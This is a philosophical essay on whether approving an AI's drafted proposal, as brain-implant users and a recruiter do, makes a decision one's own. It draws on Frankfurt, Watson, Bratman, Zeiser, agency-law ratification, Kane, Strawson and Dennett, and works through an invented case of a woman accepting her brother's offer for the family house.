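# Does approving an AI's proposal make the decision one's own?

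## What does it mean for a decision to be one's own?

A person owns a decision when it is properly theirs. In ordinary life, ownership is usually clear. Someone who reads a letter, thinks it over and writes an answer has decided how to answer. Ownership is less clear when other people do part of the work, as when a minister signs a letter that a civil servant drafted, or a patient consents to an operation that a surgeon recommended.

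AI systems have made this division of labour routine. A language model can write a complete reply, treatment plan or ruling and put it to a person, who only has to say yes or no. Such a complete option is a *proposal*. An *approval* is the positive act, such as a click or a signature, needed for the proposal to take effect. Whether the approved result is the person's own decision bears on who has to explain it and who takes the blame if it goes wrong. It also matters legally, because the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Zeiser (2024) notes in *Owning Decisions* that debates about that right raise the little-studied question of what makes a decision a human one in an ethically relevant way.

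### People who speak by selecting

Some of the clearest cases come from people with paralysis who use a brain-computer interface, a device that decodes brain signals into computer commands. In July 2024 Synchron, whose implant sits in a blood vessel on the surface of the motor cortex, announced a chat feature that runs on OpenAI's models. The software uses context, such as the last thing someone said in the conversation, to predict what the user might want to answer, then shows a menu of replies. The user picks one with a single mental "click" or, if none is right, hits a refresh button, according to the CNET report excerpted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Has Been Integrated Into a Brain Implant*.

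One of the first users was Mark, a 64-year-old with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away muscle control. He told CNBC, in an interview that NBC San Diego carried, that with one or two clicks he has "the majority of a sentence done". He has used the feature to schedule a doctor's appointment and to chat about gardening, and he was impressed by how often the prompts matched what he would normally say, including the occasional curse word. Synchron's chief executive, Thomas Oxley, called the feature "a preservation of autonomy" because, he said, the implant's most important function is to preserve Mark's "ability to make choices". Oxley is taking a philosophical position, that Mark's autonomy lies in choosing and that writing the options is a service. The position is easy to accept in Mark's case because he could still speak and did not use the chat feature every time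 he used the implant.

Bradford Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In the spring of 2025 he invited questions on the social network X in a post that began "I am typing this with my brain". Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, helped write the answers. Smith told *MIT Technology Review* that he had asked Grok to expand existing text into full replies, and added: "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." Tangermann noted in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies* that one of these AI-assisted replies described Smith as "typing this straight from my brain".

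Smith also gave an example in which the AI supplied more than wording. A friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, and Smith chose an option that told the friend, in Smith's voice, to get her a bouquet of carrots. "What a creative and funny idea," he said afterwards. When Grok drafted the posts about the implant, it expanded on material that already existed, but the idea of the carrots was new to Smith. Tangermann also raised the concern that Musk controls the implant company, the chatbot and the network on which the posts appear, and that an outsider can't easily tell where a nonverbal man's intentions stop and the software's suggestions start.

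Implants have since developed in two directions. Some now decode the user's own words well enough that users don't need a menu. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, composes text by attempting to speak while four arrays of electrodes record from his motor cortex. He wrote his half of Harrell and Card, *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, this way, after using the system at home almost every day for nearly two years. In September 2026 a Neuralink participant told his partner "I love you" by thinking the phrase and then confirming it, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026). Two months later researchers at UC Davis reported a system that turns brain signals directly into speech with a delay of 10 milliseconds, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026).

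Another approach hands more over to the AI. Neuralink's engineers built a prototype at a three-day hackathon and successfully tested it on a person with the implant, according to *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (Гоменюк, 2026), published on the Russian science site N+1. The prototype starts a Grok agent when the user mentally says "Hello, Neuralink" and names a task. With these systems, AI drafting is no longer the only alternative to spelling out messages letter by letter, at least for some people in trials. They might instead use the menu for speed, as most people who use AI to answer their email do.

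### The stages of a decision

It helps to take a decision apart. Someone has to notice that there is something to decide. Someone has to generate options, evaluate them and authorize one, and then someone or something has to carry it out. (The economist Herbert Simon drew a coarser version of this division in 1960, when he split decision-making into finding the occasion, finding the courses of action and choosing among them.)

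When Mark answers a text message with Synchron's menu, he sees the message arrive, so he takes part in noticing it. The model generates the options. Evaluation happens twice, because the software narrows everything Mark might say to a handful of replies, and Mark then compares those replies with what he wants to say. His click authorizes a reply, and his phone sends it. Hitting refresh is a *veto*, an act that stops an option without putting anything in its place. It gives Mark a little influence over the options, because rejecting a batch does not specify a better one.

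Approval guarantees that a human takes part in only one of the five stages, authorizing. A careful approver will also evaluate the proposal, but the click is not evidence of this, since someone who has read the draft three times and someone who just wants to close the menu both click the same button.

None of this shows that people who approve a proposal don't own the decision. Someone who buys a house that an estate agent found did not generate the option, but the purchase is clearly still theirs. People often delegate noticing and carrying out, apparently without making the decision any less their own. The dispute is about the two middle stages: whether a person can leave generating options entirely to something else, and how much evaluating they must do before their authorization counts at all.

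### Who is speaking

In his essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman made a related distinction for speech, arguing that the ordinary word "speaker" combines several roles. The *animator* utters the words. The *author* selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the one whose position the words state and who is committed by them. In casual conversation one person fills all three roles. When an ambassador reads out a statement that a junior official drafted, the ambassador is the animator, the official is the author and the government is the principal.

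Smith's videos separate roles that a single speaker appears to fill. The animator is a synthetic voice that a company cloned from recordings of Smith made before he lost his voice. The principal is Smith, who comes close to a textbook claim to that role when he says he is responsible for the content while using AI to draft it. Approval clearly makes a person a principal, because by sending the message Smith puts his name to it, and other people may treat it as his position.

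Goffman's definition does not settle whether approval makes the user an author. Choosing one reply out of several is a kind of selecting, so a user who picks from a menu might qualify as an author in a coarse sense, by selecting whole sentences. But a person who sees a single draft and accepts it has selected very little. Being the principal is not enough to own a decision either, since an ambassador's statement can commit a minister who did not know it was being drafted.

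### Three kinds of responsibility

Smith's word "responsible" is also ambiguous. The philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker have distinguished senses of it that usually apply together. *Attributability* means that a decision expresses the person's own values, and it is the sense that concerns whose decision it was. *Answerability* means that others can ask the person to justify the decision. *Accountability* means that others may fairly blame, sanction or praise the person for it, which on Watson's view normally requires that the person knew what they were doing and had control over it.

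Zeiser describes a case in which they diverge. Susan recruits for a large company and has one job to fill. On her own, she would aim for gender balance and diversity, sometimes put team spirit or a specialist skill first, and look for a good work ethic while avoiding workaholics. But she is short of time, so she uses an AI tool that ranks the applications and recommends candidates. She understands the tool fairly well, but she does not know exactly how it weighs experience against education or how it treats an applicant's declared commitment to diversity.

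Suppose Susan approves the top name and a rejected applicant complains. She may well be accountable, because she relied on the tool knowing that parts of it were opaque to her, and Zeiser allows that a person can deserve blame for such negligence. Her answerability is poor, because she can report only that the tool ranked the winner first, which is not a reason for preferring one person to another. Zeiser also finds a gap in attributability wherever a tool presupposes values that significantly influence the outcome and that the user has not endorsed. The decision is then "less *hers*" than it would have been had she understood those values and accepted them. Even if the tool happened to weigh everything as Susan does, on Zeiser's account the match would not express her agency, because she has no insight into the values built into the tool.

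That last demand is strong. Recruiters who work without software often cannot say why a candidate seemed right, and few people would conclude that somebody else made the choice. Zeiser could reply that a hunch at least comes from the recruiter's own values, even when she cannot put them into words. If so, Susan has attributability but little answerability when she follows a hunch unaided. When she clicks on the top name, she has accountability but little of the other two.

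The philosopher Angela Smith rejects the threefold division, holding that being open to demands for justification is the only kind of moral responsibility. Even so, a company can ask who should take the blame for a hire or whose judgement the hire reflects, and these are different questions. Whether a decision is one's own is closest to the second question, and so to attributability.

It is also distinct from *felt ownership*, the experience that a decision or a piece of work is one's own, which psychologists measure with questionnaires. People sometimes retell a joke, sincerely believing they made it up. Conversely, a father who signs the consent form for his child's operation may feel that the doctors decided, although the consent was his to give or refuse. Mark's observation that the prompts often match what he would say concerns how well the model predicts him. Correctly predicting what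 someone would have decided does not mean that the person has decided it.

### Mara's reply

An invented case lets us vary one thing at a time. Mara cannot speak or type, so she communicates through an implant. She and her brother each own half of the family house, and he writes to offer her €200,000 for her half. In every version, he receives a message in which Mara accepts, and only how that message is produced changes.

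| Version | How the reply comes about | What sends it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mara works out what she wants to say and composes it herself, as Harrell does. | Mara sends it. |
| A | The AI writes one draft, which accepts the offer. | Mara approves the draft. |
| B | The AI writes three drafts: one accepts, one declines, one asks for more time. | Mara picks the acceptance. |
| C | The AI writes a draft, and Mara edits it; she adds that she wants to keep the piano. | Mara approves the edited text. |
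| D | Months earlier, Mara set a rule that the AI accept any offer above €180,000. The AI applies it. | The earlier rule sends it. |
| E | The AI writes a draft and tells Mara that it will go out in an hour unless she stops it. | The hour passes. |

Versions A, B and C each contain an approval. Version D contains a *standing authorization*, a single permission that covers a whole class of later actions. Mara evaluated a price when she set the rule, but she never evaluated this offer. Version E contains only a veto that Mara did not use, and her silence looks the same whether she agreed, hesitated or fell asleep. The *fallback*, which is what happens if she rejects the proposal, can also vary. In version A, it matters whether Mara would then write her own reply or her brother would get no answer.

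Intuitions divide most sharply over Version A, and one more detail shows why. Suppose the AI's draft gives a reason for accepting: Mara would rather see her brother live in the house than get a higher price from a stranger. She had not thought of that. She considers it for a while, finds that it is true of her, and clicks.

On one view, the decision is now Mara's because endorsing it is enough. She accepted the option because it fits what she values on reflection, and it does not matter who drafted it. On a rival view, a person must originate or at least shape a choice to own it. This requirement is related to what philosophers call *sourcehood*, the condition that an action's causal history begin, in the relevant sense, in the agent. On this second view the decision is not Mara's, because the AI found both the option and the reason for it, and she agreed to a decision that was complete before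 she saw it.

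## Can endorsing a choice someone else drafted make it one's own?

The view that endorsement is enough owes much to *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), an essay by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt asked how a drug addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. He answered that people have desires about their desires. Wanting the drug is a first-order desire. If someone also wants that desire to be the one that moves him to act, he has a *second-order volition*, and through it he identifies with the desire.

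Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, but the craving is always stronger. A willing addict has the same irresistible craving but is delighted with it, and would try to renew it if it began to fade. He would take the drug whatever he thought about the craving, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it of his own free will, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

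The willing addict is relevant to anyone who approves what they did not draft, because he makes a craving his own without having produced it. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone else deliberately made the man an addict, and says both may then be fully responsible for his taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment. So a desire can be a person's own even if it arose outside their control, including when someone else deliberately caused it.

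On Frankfurt's account, Mara must meet two conditions for the choice to be her own when she clicks on the single draft in Version A, with its new reason for letting her brother have the house. She must actually want to sell, since nobody can coherently want to be moved by a desire they lack. She must also want that desire to be what moves her, rather than her dread of a quarrel or her wish to clear the message. The desire can be one she acquired thirty seconds ago by reading the draft. If she clicks without caring what moves her, she is a wanton for that moment, as Frankfurt thinks adults sometimes are. The two extra drafts in Version B change little, because he thinks a person's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the alternatives they opted against were actually available.

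Frankfurt's account does not require much thought. He says that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake. He mentions someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what it is. Frankfurt sets the case aside as non-standard, but users who trust an assistant enough might take the same attitude to its drafts. If that counted as identification, a reply could be Mara's own even if she had not read it.

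### Making up one's mind

Frankfurt later required more than a second-order volition, because a person can have conflicting ones. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he argued that a person identifies with a desire by deciding in its favour without reservation. He compared this to checking a sum repeatedly, an example that MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes also discuss. The person checking can stop without being arbitrary once he is confident that another check would give the same answer.

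Chen (2024), in *Frankfurt's concept of identification*, explains how Frankfurt's account applies to mixed feelings. Someone who wants both to see a film and to play football can do one now and the other later. Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father, could not satisfy both feelings in turn. Mara's problem may be closer to his if she wants her brother to have the house but also wants to keep her half because she grew up there. In that case, wholeheartedness requires her to make up her mind before her click can make the decision her own. If she decides to let her brother have the house, she may still wish to keep her half, but she no longer stands behind that wish.

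Chen thinks this is too strong and proposes that *weak identification*, in which a person actively endorses a desire while still feeling some conflict, is enough for ownership. That seems right about family houses, which people often sell with regret, since few would say the regret made the sale somebody else's decision.

### Judging that it is the thing to do

Watson's more basic objection, in *Free Agency* (1975), was that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it only adds one more competitor to a conflict of desires. A person could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Watson did not think it helped to call a commitment decisive, since that merely rules out questions about still higher-order desires.

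Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends they would, in a cool and honest moment, say make up a good and defensible life. Watson calls these values the *valuational system*, and whatever actually moves the person to act the *motivational system*. Combined with factual beliefs, the values yield judgements about what to do, all things considered. In his view, people act freely to the extent that these judgements determine their actions.

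Watson's account fits the approval of drafts better than Frankfurt's does. Frankfurt describes an agent who surveys the desires he already has. Watson objects that "agents frequently formulate values concerning alternatives they had not hitherto desired". They ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and they can ask this about a course someone else has proposed.

Mara's click must then express a judgement that she should sell, and that judgement must cause the click. She could sincerely want to sell and still fail this test. Watson describes people whose upbringing left them with an aversion to divorce that persists after they stop seeing any justification for staying married. Mara might similarly accept because her family taught her never to refuse her brother, a rule she no longer believes in. Watson also warns that a desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts, so that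 they would judge differently before and after. A warm, well-phrased draft might well have the same effect, so it matters whether Mara still agrees with it the next morning.

"All things considered" also requires more of Mara in Version A than in Version B. Version A shows her only one draft, so it is up to her to think of declining or asking for more time. Version B shows her both of those options, but she still has to compare them.

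### Policies about what counts

Michael Bratman, best known for a theory of intentions as parts of plans, agrees with Watson that adding more desires doesn't settle which ones speak for a person. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Structures of Agency*, a collection of his papers, he thinks *self-governing policies* settle it. These are general commitments about how much weight to give various considerations when deliberating, such as a policy of giving no weight to one's desire for revenge. They can speak for a person because plans and policies connect that person's present to their past and future. An intention to do something tomorrow refers to the same person who will carry it out, whereas a desire can last for years without making that connection.

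In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes self-governance as guidance by a practical standpoint that is coherent enough to show where the person stands. Plans and policies make up much of that standpoint. Among other things, plans filter options, and they can filter options from any source.

Suppose Mara has put family before money for years. The draft's reason then matches a policy she already has, and if that policy guides her approval, she governs herself in giving it. If she has no such policy, she would have to commit herself, at least roughly, to weighing family and money that way in future, not just like the sentence. That is a lot to ask of someone clicking to approve a draft, and it might be too much for a decision she will face only once.

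Bratman's account also applies to a series of choices. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. If the young man decides to stay and later switches, while still thinking neither value outweighs the other, each choice may express something he values, but he governs himself less well over time. Version B makes this kind of switching easy. Mara could pick the acceptance on Monday and, when her brother writes back, pick a draft that declines.

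None of the three philosophers requires that the option come from the agent. They had good reason not to, because they wanted to explain how people relate to cravings, habits and appetites they never chose to have. If only the motives a person originated counted as their own, they would have very few.

### Values the approver cannot see

Mara can at least read the reason in her draft. Susan, the recruiter, sees only a ranked list of names, not the weights the tool used to rank them. This creates what Zeiser calls the *attributability gap*.

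Better data would not close this gap. A tool can have every fact about an applicant right and still weigh them differently from Susan, for example by treating ten years at one firm as a sign of loyalty when she would see a lack of curiosity. Zeiser considers such disagreements more pressing for attributability than factual errors, because the tool then promotes different values from its user's.

On Zeiser's account, a lucky match between the tool's values and Susan's would not make the decision hers either, because she needs actual insight into the tool's weights. This requirement goes beyond an intuition about implicit bias that the philosopher Robin Zheng identified: someone who would endorse the bias's influence on learning of it differs morally from someone who would not. Taken alone, that intuition would let Susan claim the decision as long as she would approve of the weights if she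 learned of them.

The requirement makes sense if expressing a value means more than matching it. When the match is accidental, Susan's regard for team spirit plays no part in selecting the candidate. Had she cared only about specialist skills, she would have received the same proposal and approved it. Frankfurt's willing addict has a stronger claim to his action than Susan has to her choice, since in Frankfurt's view the craving moves him partly because he wants it to, while her values have no effect on which candidate is chosen.

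Zeiser considers three remedies, one of which is to show users the tool's values so that they can endorse or reject them. Software can show which changes to an application would have changed its rank, but such explanations are limited. A heat map can show which part of a scan a model relied on, but not whether relying on that part was reasonable, which a doctor needs to know. Similarly, a treatment recommender trained on other doctors' past choices can show what they would probably do, but not the considerations that justify it.

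Another remedy is to let users set the values themselves. Zeiser prefers systems in which people state or select their preferences to systems that predict preferences from personal data, because prediction makes it harder for users to identify the values the system is using. The same concern applies to Mara's drafts, which are presumably predictions of what she would want to say.

The remaining option is to keep value judgements out of the tool. An image classifier might label a mole "potentially cancerous" and leave the doctor to decide whether to remove it, watch it or do nothing. Zeiser doubts this can fully work, since people make value judgements when they choose what to measure and which data to collect. This option isn't available for an AI that drafts acceptances, because a finished reply already contains a recommendation.

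Zeiser's gap can also arise when a draft is easy to read. The AI wrote an acceptance rather than, for example, a counter-offer of €230,000, and the reason given in the draft may not be what led the model to write it. Still, Mara is better off than Susan because she knows her brother and the house, so she can check the whole option against what she cares about. Susan hasn't read the hundreds of applications, so she can't check the top name against them.

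### Ratification in law

A proposal also brings in beliefs. If the draft mentions that prices in the street have fallen, Mara may accept partly for that reason, and it isn't obvious what would make that belief hers. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* objects that the hierarchical view, on which a desire becomes one's own by being ratified at a higher level, should extend to beliefs but doesn't.

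The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a rule about missing facts. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of the American common law on the subject, covers *ratification* in its fourth chapter. Suppose a human assistant, without permission, accepts the brother's offer by letter in Mara's name on Monday. On Thursday Mara reads the letter and says she stands by it. The letter then has the same legal effect as if the assistant had been authorized on Monday. Mara need not say anything, since conduct that reasonably implies consent, such as keeping the deposit, can be enough.

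She must ratify the whole transaction, so she can't keep the price and drop a clause about the piano. She is too late if her brother has already withdrawn, and she generally can't hold him to the deal if the house has burned down. Ratification also doesn't bind her if she was missing material facts without realizing it. If she knew she was missing facts and went ahead anyway, a court may find that she took the risk.

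That last distinction applies well to AI. Susan knows that parts of her tool are opaque, so she resembles someone who takes the risk. Mara would have a better excuse if the draft summarized her brother's letter but left out a condition he had attached to the money.

These rules don't require the sale to fit Mara's values or require her to be wholehearted about it. Ratification makes her the principal in Goffman's sense, but the assistant still composed the letter. The backdating is a legal device that doesn't require anyone to believe Mara decided anything on Monday. She might ratify out of exhaustion and be bound by a sale that expresses very little about her. She might also endorse the sale wholeheartedly on Thursday but be unable to ratify it because her brother withdrew on Wednesday.

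The doctrine covers AI drafts only by analogy. In Version A, Mara approves the reply before it goes out, so she accepts the offer herself, using software to write the reply. Ratification would fit better if the AI had sent the reply first and she had approved it later. Even then it would be an analogy, because the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as agents whose acts someone could ratify.

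### Is endorsement too cheap?

According to *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care*, minimal versions of theories that base autonomy on reflection face fatal counterexamples, while robust versions demand too much of people we intuitively count as autonomous. Both problems also arise when someone approves an AI's draft.

Chen argues that a decision can be wholehearted and still arbitrary. Chen describes an agent who reflects on a desire, endorses it without any doubt and, when asked why, says "I just feel like it", and compares this to rolling a die. Someone going through a queue of well-written replies could endorse every one of them in this way, since an agreeable draft is easy to accept.

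A defender of endorsement can reply with a counterfactual test. Would Mara, with the same values, have rejected a draft that accepted €120,000, or one that told her brother that she never cared about the house? If so, her approval of the actual draft depended on her values, even though she found nothing in that draft to object to. If she would have clicked anyway, she was only rubber-stamping it.

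The test has to concern what Mara would have tried to do. Suppose that her implant has a fault she does not know about, and would have sent the acceptance even if she had rejected it. Her considered yes would still be her own. Similarly, the willing addict would take the drug even if he came to hate it, but he would then be fighting the craving.

A person's approval can also be sensitive to some of their values but not others. Susan would reject a ranking that put an unqualified applicant first. She is also wary of workaholics, but she probably wouldn't notice if the tool slightly favoured them. Her approval is sensitive to competence but not to work habits, and Zeiser would locate the gap roughly there.

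A harder problem is that rejecting offensive drafts doesn't show that the accepted one fits. Suppose Mara would have turned down anything insulting or absurdly cheap, but would have approved a polite refusal as readily as she approved the acceptance. She passes the test, yet whether she sells depends on which draft the AI wrote. Perhaps her values don't settle the matter, just as the values of Sartre's young man didn't settle his. But he had to decide by committing himself, whereas Mara's decision was determined by the draft she was given. So the test should also include whether she would have approved the opposite.

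The philosopher John Christman has a theory with a similar structure. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes it as holding that a competent person is autonomous with respect to a value or commitment if they would not feel alienated from it after sustained, undistorted reflection on it and on how they came to have it. Quante objects that this condition is too weak if only deep alienation counts against autonomy. The rejection test is open to the same objection, because a person can fail to be repelled by a draft without endorsing it. The test also takes Mara's values as given, so it would not reveal whether months of reading the AI's drafts had shaped them.

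### Is endorsement too demanding?

The opposite objection is that people do many things without reflection that are still their own. They thank bus drivers, snap at their children and agree to dinner on Friday. Quante connects this with the political worry that a theory with overly strict requirements will not count many ordinary decisions as autonomous, and so will give other people an excuse to override them. The worry is acute for people like Mara. If the quick replies she picks from a menu did not count as hers, her small talk would be doubted in a way that a speaking person's blurted remarks are not.

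Some things are ours even though we reject them on reflection. Chen points out that people acknowledge laziness or envy as their own while trying to overcome it. According to the MIT notes, Frankfurt understood identifying with a desire as accepting it, so a person can identify with a desire, even one they consider trivial. Mara can therefore make "See you at six" her own without consulting her deepest values.

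Frankfurt also denied that identification takes deliberate effort. He wrote that some people are naturally moved by kindness when they want to be kind, without any forethought. Bratman similarly holds that people who can step back and reflect need not always do so. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that Bratman's policies can cover both the times when people reflect and the times when they don't. A person with a policy against giving weight to their *desire* for revenge might still reason that revenge is justified, without considering the desire. De Mello Ribeiro argues in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* that agents may be autonomous without such policies.

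Quante himself proposes giving accounts of autonomy a default-and-challenge structure. A person's choices would count as autonomous unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, so nobody would have to show that they reflected first. This rule is attractive for ordinary life, and under it most of what Mara says through a menu would count as autonomous.

It is less clear that the default should extend to every unreflective approval. A kind person's thoughtless kindness is theirs because their kindness produced it. If Mara blurted out to her brother, "Take the house, I'd rather you had it," the outburst would reveal something about her even if she hadn't thought about it. If she approves the same words in a model's draft without thinking, they mainly reveal what the model predicted, and her click shows only that she did not object. She could make the words as much her own by reading the draft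 carefully and judging it for herself. If she doesn't, they are less hers than the outburst would have been, and the only difference between the two cases is where the words came from, which the endorsement theories were supposed to make irrelevant.

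## Must a decision begin with the person who makes it?

The idea that an action belongs to the person who starts it is much older than the endorsement theories. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an action voluntary when its *moving principle*, or what sets it going, is in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. An action is forced when the moving principle is outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Aristotle also considers sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Nobody would do that for its own sake, but the sailors move their own limbs, so he thinks the action is more like a voluntary one than a forced one.

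Mara's click in Version A passes this test as long as she knows what the draft says. If the draft misstated the price, Aristotle would not call her acceptance of that price voluntary. But the moving-principle requirement is very easy to satisfy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, nobody can act without initiating the action, so everyone who clicks on purpose has initiated the click.

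The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm had a stricter view of what counts as starting something. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) uses Aristotle's example of a man whose hand moves a staff, which moves a stone. The man's muscles move his hand, and some event in his brain moves the muscles. Chisholm argues that if earlier events outside the man's control caused that brain event, the man could not have prevented what followed and isn't responsible for it. If nothing caused the brain event, nobody is responsible. So for the man to be responsible, he himself must have caused at least one event in the chain, without any other event making him do so. Philosophers now call this *agent causation*.

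If an agent causes an event and nothing else in the agent brings it about, how does it differ from an event that just happens? Chisholm replies that the only difference is that the agent caused it, and that causation between events is no easier to explain. He concedes that this answer may not be entirely satisfying.

Even if a decision must begin with the person who makes it, agent causation gives us no special reason to distrust approvals. Chisholm says a person isn't responsible for an act if someone else forces his finger onto a trigger, or if he acts under hypnosis. Nor is he responsible if his own beliefs and desires caused the act, unless he was responsible for having them. If Mara's affection for her brother made her click inevitable, and she never had any say over that affection, then the sale isn't hers. But it wouldn't be hers in Version 0 either, where the same affection makes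 her write the same answer herself.

### Forming one's own will

Robert Kane, another American philosopher, also thinks that free will is incompatible with determinism, but he wants to explain free will without a special kind of cause. His *Libertarianism* (2009) defines it as the power to be the ultimate creator and sustainer of one's own ends or purposes. This power requires *ultimate responsibility*. To be ultimately responsible for an action, a person must be responsible for anything that is a sufficient condition, cause or motive for it. If Mara's character fully explains why she gives way to her brother, she is ultimately responsible for giving way only if she is at least partly responsible, through earlier choices, for having that character.

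This demand could go back forever, because those earlier choices also came from a character. Kane stops the regress with *self-forming actions*, which are choices that have no sufficient cause or motive, in which the person could have done otherwise, and which help to make them who they are. Later actions can come from the resulting character and still be free.

In *Free Will and the Dialectic of Selfhood* (2009), Kane gives the example of a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to call for help, out of conscience, and going on, out of ambition. Kane imagines two connected networks of neurons in her brain, one for each set of motives, each creating noise that makes it harder for the other to reach the threshold for a choice. It is undetermined which network will reach its threshold. But she is trying to do both things,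 so whichever she does, she succeeds at something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts as hers.

Kane compares this to an assassin who might miss because of an undetermined twitch in his arm. If the assassin hits the prime minister, he can't excuse himself by pointing out that he might have missed.

Mara's click could be a self-forming action in this sense if she is torn about selling and settles the conflict by approving the draft. Kane's conditions concern the state of her will when she chooses, not who wrote the text. Writing a letter herself without inner conflict would be a worse candidate.

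### The source of the will and the source of the option

People who say that a decision must "come from" the person may mean that the person must be the ultimate source of the will behind the choice (sourcehood), or that the person must have thought of the option or the reasons for it (origination). Chisholm and Kane defend versions of sourcehood. People who worry about AI drafts often have origination in mind, so they can't simply borrow arguments from the free will debate.

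A person can be the source of a decision without having thought of the option she chooses. Suppose the businesswoman in Kane's example is so shocked that she does not think of calling for help until a passer-by suggests it. She still has to choose between her conscience and her career, and on Kane's account she forms her own will in choosing.

Origination does not guarantee sourcehood either. Kane discusses *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a community in which behavioural engineers condition people from birth to want only what they can have. If a member of this community invented a new irrigation system and decided to build it, the decision would begin with him. But the engineers would have given him his wish to be useful, along with all his other wishes, so on Kane's account he would not be the ultimate source of his will.

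When an AI that drafts replies gives Mara a new reason to sell, it affects where her decision originates. If years of such drafts gradually made her into someone who always gives way to her family, they would also have changed her will. Kane thinks people feel revulsion when they discover that others have manipulated them into their wishes, because they realize that they were not their own persons. The rejection test misses this kind of influence, which gives sourcehood theories an advantage. But on these theories the main concern is the years of drafts, and one new reason that Mara can examine and reject is much less worrying.

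### If nobody starts from nothing

Taken strictly, both demands rule out far too much. For sourcehood, the British philosopher Galen Strawson has made the general case. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, sets out what he calls the Basic Argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what they do, they must be truly responsible for how they are, at least in certain respects.
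3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. But nobody can make such a choice without already having some principles of choice, such as values or preferences.
5. To be truly responsible for those principles, they must have chosen them too, in the light of still earlier principles, and so on without end.

Mara might sell because she puts family before money. Perhaps she adopted that priority on purpose after a bad quarrel, because she already valued peace at home. If we keep asking where each value came from, we reach her genes and her childhood. Strawson adds that chance cannot make her responsible, because nobody is responsible for what happens at random.

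He puts the same point to Kane. If someone's efforts improve their character, and those efforts come partly from the character they already had and partly from undetermined events, why aren't they merely lucky? The assassin example doesn't quite answer this. It shows that a risk of failure doesn't excuse someone who succeeds at the one thing they attempt. The businesswoman, however, is trying to do two things, and it is hard to see how leaving it undetermined which effort succeeds makes her any more responsible for the result. Fiorello (2025) tries to answer the luck objection by combining self-forming actions with a narrative view of personal identity. According to *Libertarian Control and Ultimate Responsibility* (2023), Kane's model of how character develops leaves people with very limited ultimate responsibility for their characters.

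By "true" responsibility, Strawson means the kind that would at least make sense of eternal punishment in hell or reward in heaven. He accepts that people can be responsible in weaker senses, for instance by acting without compulsion or threats. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, rejects the Basic Argument, partly because common sense supports the requirement of self-creation in some places and contradicts it in others. Whether or not the argument succeeds, it doesn't distinguish Mara's click from a letter she composed alone. If it succeeds, she isn't ultimately responsible for either, and if it fails, it gives no reason to deny her responsibility for either.

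Strict origination has a similar problem. In Version 0, Mara writes everything herself, but her brother proposed that she sell her half of the house. She didn't invent the language she answers in either. Many options would not exist without other people. Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, explains that for the philosopher Joseph Raz this is true of professions and marriage. Someone can regularly design buildings without being an architect, or live with a partner without being married, because professions and marriage depend on social recognition. If people owned only the decisions whose options they had invented, nobody could own the decision to marry.

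Even ideas that occur to us without help are not fully our doing. Nobody can choose to have a particular thought before having it, since choosing it would require already having it in mind. This is a problem for a defender of origination, who might fall back on the weaker demand that the idea at least occur to the person without help. If Mara's decision to sell is hers when the reason just occurs to her, something she did afterwards must have made it hers.

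### Generating and selecting

In *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a model of decisions along these lines. He wanted to find a sensible place for chance in human decisions, and he put it at the beginning because he thought it would be mad for something like a coin flip to intervene after someone had worked out what was best. In his model, a *consideration-generator* produces thoughts about the decision, partly by chance. The person then throws out the irrelevant ones, weighs the rest and decides.

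His example is Jones, who has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of six considerations and accepts the Swarthmore job because of them. Then she thinks of a seventh, which would certainly have led her to choose Chicago. If chance determined whether she thought of it in time, nobody could have predicted her choice, even with complete knowledge of her beliefs and preferences. But whichever job she took, she would have had an intelligible reason for taking it.

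Dennett thinks this model helps explain why people feel that their moral decisions are their own. He quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to recognize what matters among them. Valéry thought that what we call genius is mostly the work of the one who recognizes. Dennett also gives weight to the decision to stop deliberating. Jones knows she could keep looking for considerations, but she decides she has done enough and accepts responsibility even though she may be wrong.

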